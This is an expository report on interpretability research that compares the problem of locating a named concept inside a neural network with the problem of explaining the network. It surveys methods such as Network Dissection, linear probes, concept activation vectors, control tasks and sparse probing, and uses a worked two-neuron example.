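# Locating a given concept inside a neural network, and whether this is as hard as explaining the network

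## What it means to locate a concept in a network

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks work internally. People choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its millions or billions of parameters, which come with no labels. Most interpretability research addresses what this report calls the explanation problem, which is to work out what a given part of a trained network computes and how. The locating problem starts instead from a concept, meaning a property of inputs that a person can name and label, such as "dog", "French text" or "false statement". The task is then to find which parts of the network encode that concept.

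Researchers do not agree on whether locating a concept is as hard as explaining the network, partly because they use terms loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers use even "concept" and "feature" inconsistently. Studies described in the same terms can therefore support very different conclusions. For instance, showing that an intervention changes a behaviour establishes much less than identifying the mechanism behind it.

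### Neurons, layers and directions

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and passes a new list to the layer after. A neuron is the unit that produces one number on that list, and the number it outputs for a given input is its activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work one out by hand. The layer before has activations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the neuron has a weight for each: 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. It multiplies and adds, which gives 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. Then it applies an activation function, here the common one called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, so the activation stays at 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, arrives at a negative sum and outputs zero. (In image models the word "neuron" often means a filter, which outputs a whole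 map of values across the picture.)

A layer's activations together form a vector, a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, such as half of neuron 1 minus twice neuron 7. It yields one number per input, just as a neuron does, so researchers can treat it as a single unit and ask what it stands for. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the well-known example of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction of their own. In this report, "component" means anything one can point to in a network: a layer, a neuron, a direction, or an attention head, which moves information between words in the transformer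 networks behind today's language models.

In some layers, there is no reason to look at individual neurons rather than other directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you multiply a word embedding by a random invertible matrix, and multiply the weights that follow by the inverse, the model behaves exactly as before, although every axis now represents something different. An activation function prevents this change of axes because it acts on each neuron separately. This makes the neurons' axes special and gives concepts some tendency to line up with them.

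Some neurons do line up with a single concept. Feucht and Bau recount an experiment on a network that classifies photographs by scene, in which switching off a single unit that responded to snow cut the accuracy for "ski resort" by 9 to 10 percentage points. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Dreyer and colleagues found two in a late layer of the image classifier ResNet50. One responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, and the other to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. An essay on the Alignment Forum, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, gives a sense of how common such neurons are in language models. Researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the roughly 307,000 neurons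 in GPT-2, a model from 2019, and only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation. Some of the remaining neurons may have no describable pattern at all. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) still describe polysemantic neurons as widespread in newer models.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A space with 1,000 axes has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, since the presence of one concept makes others look faintly present too. Elhage and colleagues studied when superposition occurs by training very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the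 time, the trained network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, and so seldom occurred together, the network stored extra ones on overlapping directions.

Large models are certainly under this pressure. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that a language model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words), along with anything more abstract, in at most a few thousand dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites as direct evidence a 2024 result in which researchers extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, which has far fewer dimensions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The count alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researcher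 chooses the dictionary's size. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that a big enough dictionary ends up with one entry per data point, and leaves open whether superposition is true of these networks or merely a useful way to think about them.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either. Suppose a layer has ten thousand neurons and represents only ten concepts, each along a direction diagonal to the neurons. Every neuron involved will respond to several concepts, but the concepts do not outnumber the neurons, and a change of axes would separate them cleanly. If the same layer represented a million concepts, no change of axes could do that. The Alignment Forum essay stresses this distinction because many methods for untangling concepts work only in the first case.

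### Starting from the part or from the concept

Sharkey and colleagues divide the field by where the work starts. In reverse engineering, researchers break a network into components, then form and test a hypothesis about what each one does. This "identifies the roles of network components". In concept-based interpretability, researchers start with a concept the network might use and look for components that correspond to it, which "identifies network components for given roles". Reverse engineering can turn up things that nobody thought to look for, while a search for a given concept can find only that concept.

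On paper the two searches look almost the same. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a concept as a function c that assigns each input x a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the concept is present. A neuron is likewise a function f from inputs to activations, and they let "neuron" cover directions as well. To name a neuron, one goes through a set C of candidate concepts and keeps the one that matches best on some measure of similarity, such as accuracy:

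ĉ = the c in C that maximises sim(f, c).

Locating holds c fixed and searches over a set F of components:

f̂ = the f in F that maximises sim(f, c).

The score is the same, but somebody has to write the set C, whereas F comes from the network. If F contains only single neurons, it is finite. However, Davies and Khakzar (2024) warn in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that a model with billions of parameters has millions of neurons, and that there is no accepted method for deciding which ones deserve attention. If F contains every direction in a layer, it is infinite.

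Even a good match between f and c falls far short of explaining the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as a "what" plus a "where". The "what" is an algorithm that tracks the network's internal computation but is simpler than the network. The "where" is the algorithm's location in the network. In the paper's example, a vision model recognises rectangles. The algorithm might be to detect edges, detect right angles, then check that there are four right angles. The "where" then has to include which modules do each step and which activations count as "right angle present".

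They write the "where" as a pair (S, τ). S is a circuit, the subset of the network's neurons and connections responsible for the behaviour. τ is a translation from the activations of groups of neurons into values of the algorithm's variables. A good translation must be consistent, meaning that running the network one step and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm one step. Someone who has located "right angle" knows one entry of τ. That entry is part of the "where", which is itself half of a full explanation. The other half is what the network does with the concept.

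Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies: "where-then-what", in which researchers isolate a circuit and then interpret it, and "what-then-where", in which they start with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for its variables. Locating a given concept is closest to "what-then-where", with a single concept in place of a whole algorithm.

### What "encodes" can mean

The locating problem asks which components *encode* a concept, and researchers use that verb for at least three different findings.

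In the least demanding sense, locating a concept means finding a neuron whose activation is high when the concept is present and low otherwise. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call these gnostic neurons, after the hypothetical brain cell that fires only for one's grandmother. One can look for them by running labelled inputs through the network and comparing activations. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) proposes scoring this selectivity with information theory, without training another model.

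A concept is decodable if a probe can recover it. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the concept from a layer's activations, for instance to tell German text from other text. If the probe is linear, its weights define a direction in the layer's activation space, which is the proposed location of the concept. This can work even if no single neuron is selective for the concept. Whether a concept counts as decodable depends on how powerful a probe one allows. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of the retina in *Use and usability*, a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. The retina's signals carry information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear decoder cannot extract it, and the brain needs many further steps to do so. A complex enough decoder would extract it from the raw signals, so if any decoder is allowed, the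 retina counts as encoding the concept "dog".

Neither finding shows that the network uses the concept. It uses a concept if changing the concept's encoding changes the network's output in the way we would expect for that concept. The snow unit passes a test of this kind, as do some units that Feucht and Bau describe in a network that generates pictures of churches. Switching off twenty "tree" units removed more than half of the tree pixels. Use can also depend on context. Switching on "door" units in the same kind of network added doors to buildings but had no effect in the sky.

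A concept can be decodable from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. Baker and colleagues mention an image classifier trained only to name categories, a task for which an object's pose should be irrelevant. A linear probe can still recover the pose from the middle layers, though not from the output layer. Sharkey and colleagues make the general point that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so its result is a hypothesis to test further.

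Philosophers often include use in their definitions of representation. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) sets two conditions: the part must activate on instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. Harding's criteria, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, similarly require that activations carry information about a property and that the system use this information for its task. Baker and colleagues hold that weaker notions are adequate for other research purposes. That seems right, as long as a paper that has shown only that a concept can be decoded does not claim that the network uses it.

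### Hard in what sense

Like "encodes", the phrase "as hard as" is ambiguous. It may refer to computational difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues treat questions about a network's insides as formal computational problems and ask how the time needed to answer them grows with the size of the network. They call a question intractable if no algorithm can answer it in general without that time growing unmanageably fast.

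It may also refer to what people must supply before the search starts. Locating "false statement" takes a definition of falsehood precise enough to label examples by, and a good many examples. Rare concepts are the worst. Yan and colleagues derive guarantees for how closely a similarity score measured on a sample matches the true one. For AUROC, a common score that measures how often an input with the concept gets a higher activation than an input without it, the margin of error is

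√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) ),

where n is the number of labelled inputs, ρ the share of them that contain the concept, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Put in numbers, a concept present in one input out of a thousand needs about 250 times as many labelled inputs as one present in half of them, for the same guarantee. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels at the start, but someone has to work out afterwards what its features mean.

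The phrase may also refer to how certain we can be of the result. If several locations pass every test, even unlimited computing power and perfect labels would not settle whether any one of them is the right one. Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks that neither the "what" nor the "where" need be unique. A method can be easy in one of these three senses and hard in another. A linear probe takes little compute, but it can require a lot of labelling, and it doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe found.

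There are five main views on whether locating a concept is as hard as explaining the network. The most optimistic is that locating is easier, because the searcher already knows what to look for. Another is that a complete method for either problem would also solve the other. Researchers who work with interventions argue that a location is only a guess until changing it has the predicted effect, and that showing this is the hard part. Others argue that a network may not contain the concepts we use, which is a concern for anyone who hopes to redirect an AI's goals by locating human values inside it. The last view is that many concepts have no single location, because the network spreads them over many components.

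### A network with two neurons

A network small enough to check by hand will help in comparing these views. Its input contains two concepts, a and b, each either absent (0) or present (1). It has one layer of two neurons:

- neuron 1 = a + b
- neuron 2 = a − b

Neither neuron applies an activation function, so activations can be negative. The output is neuron 1 minus neuron 2, which is (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b. Both neurons mix the two concepts, although with two neurons for two concepts there is no superposition. Only four inputs are possible:

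| a | b | Neuron 1 (a + b) | Neuron 2 (a − b) | Output (2b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

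## The view that locating is the easier problem

The network with two neurons shows why many researchers consider locating the easier problem. Suppose someone wants to find concept a in it and knows which of the four inputs contain a. A threshold on a single neuron can sort at most three of the four inputs correctly, because neuron 1 outputs 1 whether only a or only b is present, and neuron 2 outputs 0 whether both concepts are present or neither is. But half the sum of the two neurons is ((a + b) + (a − b)) / 2, which equals a. The searcher can therefore locate a without looking at the network's output or knowing that the output equals 2b.

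Researchers can look for a concept in a network of any size by using labelled examples to fit a probe, or some other simple model, to the activations of one layer. They don't need to understand what happens before or after that layer. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviewed more than thirty methods for associating concepts with the internals of image networks, and many of them follow this pattern.

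The searcher can also measure success simply, by checking how well the small model labels examples it has not seen. People trying to explain a network usually lack such a simple measure. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) points out that the examples are also reusable. Once somebody has collected French and non-French text, they can use it to look for "French" in any language model.

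### Searching neuron by neuron

The most direct way to locate a concept is to check a layer's neurons one at a time. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced a way to do this for image classifiers in *Network Dissection*. They merged several data sets into one, called Broden, whose labels cover 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, objects and parts of objects. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. Since the neurons here are filters, one can compare where a neuron is active in a picture with where people see the concept.

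For each neuron k, Bau and colleagues find the threshold T_k that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures:

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.

They enlarge the neuron's map to the size of the picture and keep the region above the threshold, M_k(x). Let L_c(x) be the region of picture x that the labels assign to concept c. The score is the area where the two regions overlap, divided by the area they cover together, with both areas summed over the pictures:

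IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

Intersection over union is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A neuron counts as a detector for the concept c if it scores above 0.04.

Bau and colleagues used these scores to name neurons, but anyone looking for "dog" can pick the neuron that scores highest for it. Computing the scores requires only running the network on the pictures, without any training.

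The bar of 0.04 is low. If the neuron's region and the concept's region have the same total area, an overlap of just under 8% of that area is enough to pass. The bar is low partly because the fixed 0.5% caps the score for large concepts. If a concept fills a tenth of all pixels, a neuron can score only about 0.05 even when every pixel it picks out belongs to the concept. Bau and colleagues found that moving the bar changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them. Still, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* objects that only a small fraction of neurons clear the bar even in ResNet, which was found to be the most interpretable network.

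A check with human raters gives a better idea of how good the matches are. It covered only neurons that people had already found interpretable in AlexNet, an early image classifier. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to Broden, which has too few simple colours and textures to describe what those neurons respond to.

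They also applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of all of them. The rotated layer carries the same information, but 80% fewer concepts had a detector in it. A single neuron in the original layer was therefore a far better place to look for a concept than an arbitrary direction.

The method's main drawback is that it needs labelled pixels. Feucht and Bau describe a later version in which a second network, trained to mark objects in pictures, supplies the labels. The search can then use any collection of pictures, but only for concepts the second network was trained to mark. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, sees an old philosophical problem here, which is that the best hypothesis from a limited list may still be false because the true one may not be on the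 list. This problem is serious for someone naming neurons, but less so for someone looking for "airplane", because they chose the concept themselves.

Räz's other worry applies to both. The network may detect "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where people see an airplane. If every shiny tube in the data set is an airplane, the two concepts get the same score, and searching through neurons will not tell them apart.

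### Combining neurons

In the two-neuron network, a has no neuron of its own, and a search through single neurons would have missed it. A year after *Network Dissection*, Fong and Vedaldi, in *Net2Vec*, extended the search to combinations. They kept the thresholds T_k and learned a weight w_k for each filter, so that the predicted region for a concept is

M(x; w) = σ( Σ w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k] ).

Here A_k(x) is filter k's map, and 1[…] equals 1 where the map exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a pixel counts as part of the concept if that value is above one half. The search through single filters is the special case in which every weight but one is zero.

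Fong and Vedaldi compared the two searches on AlexNet. For marking the concept's pixels, the learned combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 92% of concepts in the first layer and 76% in the last. For telling whether a picture contains the concept, the figure was between 85% and 90% in every layer. Most of the exceptions seem to be due to a shortage of labels. In the last layer, the combination did worse at this second task for 133 concepts, 103 of which had 20 or fewer training pictures.

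When Fong and Vedaldi limited each combination to the filters with the largest weights, accuracy levelled off at around 15 of the layer's 256 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other categories.

A linear probe is the same idea without the thresholds and the pixel masks. It takes the activation vector h of a whole layer and estimates the probability that the concept is present as

p = σ(w · h + b),

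where training sets the weights w and the constant b (which has nothing to do with concept b). In the two-neuron network, a probe trained to find a can draw its boundary where neuron 1 + neuron 2 = 1, which puts both inputs with a on one side and both inputs without it on the other.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned the linear probe into a tool for people with "little to no ML expertise". The user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary. The concept need not appear among the network's own categories or in its training data. Sometimes very few pictures are enough. Using 30 pictures per concept from an image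 search engine, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more for recognising dumbbells than the other concepts they tried, which fitted earlier evidence that the network's representation of dumbbells included an arm.

To measure how much a concept matters, they use the CAV as a direction in which to nudge the activations. If f(x) is the layer's activation vector for input x, g_k the network's score for class k as a function of that vector, and v the CAV scaled to length 1, the sensitivity of the class to the concept is

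S(x) = ∇g_k(f(x)) · v.

S(x) is the rate at which the score for class k rises as the activations move along v. The TCAV score ("testing with CAVs") is the share of pictures of class k for which S(x) is positive. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the test identified stripes as important for zebras and red as important for fire engines.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A more powerful probe can find concepts that a linear one misses. But it may do so by doing the computation itself, like the decoder that finds "dog" in the retina's raw signals, in which case its accuracy shows little about the network.

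Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. Their concepts were parts of speech, with 45 possible tags, and their network was ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. "Dog" might be tag 12 in every sentence, for no reason. Such a list has no grammar in it, so the probe can only memorise it word by word. They call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

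selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The results for ELMo's first layer, in percent, were as follows.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task but became very good at memorising. Judged on accuracy alone, it would have seemed the better probe. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units removed much of the memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas dropout, the usual way to restrain probes at the time, did not reliably help. The linear probe also memorised, getting 71% of the random tags right.

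There is some doubt about what a control task measures. *Probing via Prompting (2022)* describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, but another test had suggested it was the best. The paper questions the assumption that the network's activations cannot help a probe predict random tags, and this criticism seems fair. Each word always gets the same random tag, so activations that make the word easy to identify will help any probe memorise the tags. Low selectivity can therefore reflect the layer as well as the probe.

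Researchers still use the check. Barez and colleagues include the formula in their 2026 survey, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers (2026)* adapts it to two newer language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes take activation vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning and predict which of them will recover the answer when patched in. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. A control should preserve such a shortcut and randomise everything else, so this one shuffles labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

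### Averages instead of a classifier

One way to avoid a probe that learns too much is not to train one. The difference of means requires only two averages:

d = (mean activation vector with the concept) − (mean activation vector without it).

Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, present it as the simplified form of the "pattern-CAV", which divides the covariance between the activations and the labels by a variance. The two calculations give the same vector if the labels are 0 and 1 and the variance is that of the labels.

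The difference of means and the classifier's weights can point in different directions even when both methods work. Suppose a concept raises neuron 1 and leaves neuron 2 alone, while an unrelated disturbance raises or lowers both neurons by the same amount. The classifier must subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1 to cancel the disturbance, so its weights point along (1, −1). But the concept moves the activations along (1, 0), and the difference of means recovers this direction if the disturbance is equally common in both sets of examples.

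*Navigating Neural Space (2022)* traces failures of the TCAV test to this gap. One of its experiments, with two-dimensional inputs, used a linear model with weights (1, −1), the same weights that produce the output of the two-neuron network above. The model was insensitive to the concept, so the TCAV score should have been 0.5, the value that indicates no effect, but CAVs from a standard linear classifier could give arbitrary scores.

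The difference of means has its own weakness, which is that it can give the wrong direction when concepts are correlated. In the two-neuron network, the difference of means for a is the correct direction, (1, 1), if b is equally common with and without a, but not if b is present in 75% of the examples with a and 25% of those without.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with a | 1.75 | 0.25 |
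| Mean without a | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Difference | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The direction has tilted from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5). Combining the neurons with these weights gives 1.5(a + b) + 0.5(a − b) = 2a + b, so the direction that was supposed to represent a also responds to b.

The mistake does not affect accuracy. Over the four inputs, 2a + b takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a threshold of 1.5 still perfectly separates the inputs with a from those without it. But the TCAV test gives the wrong result. The output is neuron 1 minus neuron 2, so its sensitivity to a direction (v₁, v₂) has the same sign as v₁ − v₂. For the correct direction (1, 1), the sensitivity is zero, as it should be, since the output does not depend on a. For the tilted direction, it is positive on every input, which gives the maximum TCAV score of 1. If b had been less common with a than without it, by the same margin, the direction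 would have been (0.5, 1.5) and the score 0.

Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless CAVs by training many of them, typically 500, each with a different batch of random pictures, and testing whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors (2025)* describes the usual procedure, which is to split the random pictures into equal batches, compute a score for each and average the scores. This addresses chance variation between batches but not a correlation in the concept examples, which stay the same in every run and bias every CAV in the same way. *α-TCAV (2026)* more realistically treats the concept examples as a random sample too, but if they all come from a source in which a and b occur together, new samples from it will repeat the bias.

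### Narrowing the search to a few neurons

A direction that involves every neuron in a layer locates a concept only vaguely. To narrow the location down, researchers often rank the neurons by their weights in a probe, then judge the ranking by how well the same probe performs with only the few highest-ranked neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this mixes up the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking. They studied grammatical properties such as tense and gender in a multilingual version of the language model BERT, which has 768 neurons in each layer's output. Three methods ranked the neurons. One used the weights of a linear probe, and another used a probe that assumes each neuron's activations follow a bell curve. The third, called Probeless, trained nothing and ranked each neuron by how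 far its average differs between labels:

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|,

where q(z) is the mean activation vector for words with label z, and the sum runs over pairs of labels.

They then tested each probe with different neuron rankings. If the usual method were sound, a probe with a good ranking should always beat a probe with a bad one, but this failed at least once in just over half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In some, the bell-curve probe did better with neurons in random or reverse order than the linear probe did with its own best neurons. In others, the linear probe won despite having the worse ranking. Control tasks suggested that one reason was that the bell-curve probe was memorising words.

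Rankings still have some use. With a given probe, the top-ranked neurons generally did better than a random selection, which did better than the bottom-ranked ones. The Probeless ranking was also consistent across languages. Of the 100 neurons it ranked highest for grammatical number in Spanish, 70 were also in the top 100 for French, compared with 13 expected by chance. Probeless usually did worse than the other two rankings on probe accuracy, but the neurons it chose had more effect on the model's output. This is another sign that a probe can decode information from neurons without the model using that information.

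Gurnee and colleagues tried to make the narrowing more rigorous with sparse probing, in which the probe may give non-zero weights to at most k neurons, or a single neuron when k = 1. Finding the best set of k neurons is computationally intractable in general, but there are good shortcuts. The team first discarded neurons whose average activations barely differed between the two sets of examples, then repeatedly trained a probe on the rest and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights until k were left. For small k, they could also use an exact method that proves its choice is the best.

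They ran this search for more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers they found single neurons that seemed dedicated to a context such as French text or a programming language. One neuron was active on the word "return" only if the surrounding code was in Go. Switching off the French neuron in the smallest model raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. Switching off the corresponding neuron in the largest model raised the error on French text by only 0.2%.

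In the early layers, the search found something closer to the two-neuron network. Three neurons in the same layer responded to the phrase "social security", each along with many unrelated phrases, and no single neuron stood for it. The sum of the three neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. Someone with labeled examples could find this combination without knowing what else the neurons responded to.

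To score a neuron, Gurnee and colleagues use precision, the share of the inputs it flags that really contain the concept, and recall, the share of the concept's occurrences that it flags. They combine the two as

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Separate figures for precision and recall can show how the search has gone wrong. A search for passive verbs in the 6.9-billion-parameter model turned up a neuron with high recall and low precision. It was active on every passive verb, but also on some neighbouring prepositions and some participles used as adjectives. A neuron with high precision and low recall may represent something narrower than the concept, such as French nouns instead of French.

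A score for several neurons together is harder to interpret. If one neuron predicts "athlete" badly but ten together predict it well, the network may have spread "athlete" over the ten, or it may have a neuron for each sport and no concept of an athlete. The search can also miss neurons, because it looks for the smallest set that works and may leave out any neuron that duplicates one it has already chosen.

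### Choosing the layer

All of these methods need a layer to search in. The usual solution is a layer sweep, which means running the search in every layer and keeping the one with the best score on new examples:

l* = the layer l that maximises score(l).

Kim and colleagues found that in image classifiers, CAVs for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects and people became more accurate in higher layers. This agrees with the standard view that early layers detect edges and textures and later layers combine them into objects. Bau and colleagues found the same progression in single neurons.

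Räz points out that deeper layers can lose information about the input but never gain it, because each layer depends on the input only through the one before. So when a linear probe does better in layer 5 than in layer 2, the information was already in layer 2, and the network has rearranged it so that a straight boundary can pick it out. The best layer in a sweep therefore depends on the choice of probe.

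Two reasonable scores can also point to different layers for the same concept. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe read parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from making individual words easier to identify.

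The choice of layer matters partly because the search may not find the same thing in each one. *Explaining Explainability (2024)* reports that CAVs for the same concept from different layers can be inconsistent, meaning that adding each to its own layer has different effects. It also reports that CAVs can be entangled with other concepts and can depend on where in the picture the concept appears.

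Sweeps now take little enough computation to run on a very large scale. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, searched for 12 concepts, including parts of speech and types of named entity, in every layer of two Pythia models at 19 points during training. They used three real probes and three control probes for each concept at each point, or 1,368 probes per layer. For a concept with C possible values, they kept C − 1 directions rather than one, so the location is a small subspace of the layer.

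Probe performance usually rose during training and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training objective was acting on each subspace, which followed a different pattern, sometimes with several peaks. Running probes at different points in training can therefore show when a concept became readable, but not when training was shaping it.

### Different examples, different locations

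The most damaging evidence against the view concerns the labelled examples used in the search. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues ran the standard searches twice on the same scene classifier, changing only the labelled pictures. The two sets, both parts of the Broden dataset, were ADE20k, with about 20,000 pictures, and Pascal, with about 10,000.

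Of the 123 neurons examined with *Network Dissection*, 60 received very different labels from the two data sets, ADE20k and Pascal. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Most of these neurons do not seem to respond to both concepts, since the score for the other data set's concept was usually below the threshold of 0.04.

They then trained CAVs for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the pictures. The CAVs worked well: their average AUROC was 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal, and guessing would give 50% on either. But the two CAVs for the same concept pointed in very different directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was below 0.1. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

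The two-neuron network shows how this can happen. A data set in which b tends to accompany a gives the direction (1.5, 0.5), and one in which b tends to be absent when a is present gives (0.5, 1.5). Both directions separate a perfectly, but their cosine similarity is 0.6. A real layer has hundreds of neurons and many concepts that might correlate with the target, so two successful directions could diverge far more. Ramaswamy and colleagues also suspect that differences between the data sets are responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

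Kim and colleagues found a milder case. When they used a CAV for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were all pinstripes, evidently because the chief executives in the examples used to build the CAV wore suits.

The well-known successes may also make the search seem to work more often than it does. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of a standard image network to detect the concepts in Broden, the most popular data set for this work. They measured average precision, adjusted as if each concept appeared in one picture in 365. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene categories that researchers use them to explain. For a typical Broden concept, then, the search returned a direction that detects the concept rather poorly.

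Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing examples that resemble the network's training data. That should help, but it doesn't settle which examples without the concept to use, and that choice matters as much. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a search for a "politician" neuron. If the other examples are people who are not politicians, the search may return a neuron for anything political, including the names of parties. If they are random words, it may return a neuron for people in general. The search can also miss a neuron's response to a rare concept. One of their neurons seemed to detect the titles of research papers, with an F1 score above 0.95, but paper titles made up less than half of everything that activated it. The rest were section headings, which had been too rare among the random examples to affect the score.

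To choose the right contrasts, a searcher has to guess which neighbouring concepts the network might encode instead of the intended one. Guessing well requires knowledge about the network that careful labelling cannot supply, and the search was supposed to work without that kind of knowledge.

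## The view that locating and explaining solve each other

Someone with a correct label for every part of a network could look up "politician" in the labels, without guessing which neighbouring concepts the network encodes. This suggests another answer to which problem is harder, namely that a complete solution to either locating or explaining also solves the other.

Suppose a network has n components and someone has a list of m concepts. A perfect labelling method would return the right concept for any component. To locate "dog", one would run it on all n components and keep those labelled "dog". The same n queries would also locate "cat" and every other concept. A perfect locating method would return the components that encode any given concept. To label neuron 12, one would locate each of the m concepts and note which results include neuron 12. The same m queries would also label every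 other component.

Both methods fill in the same table, which has a row for each component and a column for each concept. A labelling query fills in one row, and a locating query fills in one column. For the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and a list of 10,000 concepts, the whole table takes 307,200 labelling queries or 10,000 locating queries. But finding only "dog" requires a single column, and getting that column row by row means filling in the entire table. The two problems can therefore be equivalent in principle even if solving one through the other takes many more queries than solving it directly.

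The argument also relies on an undemanding idea of explanation. In the rectangle detector that Méloux and colleagues describe, a complete table would show which components represent edges and right angles, but not how the network gets from edges to right angles.

### Where the argument breaks down

Even perfect labels can fail to reveal a concept. In the two-neuron network, the correct labels are "a + b" and "a − b". Searching them for a neuron that represents a alone will find none, although a is half the sum of the two neurons.

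The searcher therefore has to consider combinations of components. Two neurons have three non-empty subsets, while the 768 neurons in one layer of BERT have about 10²³¹. Each subset of two or more can also be weighted in infinitely many ways. Precise labels would narrow the search, because anyone who reads "a + b" and "a − b" can work out which neurons to add, but real labels are rarely formulas. A list of the phrases that activate each of Gurnee and colleagues' three "social security" neurons would not make it obvious that the neurons should be added.

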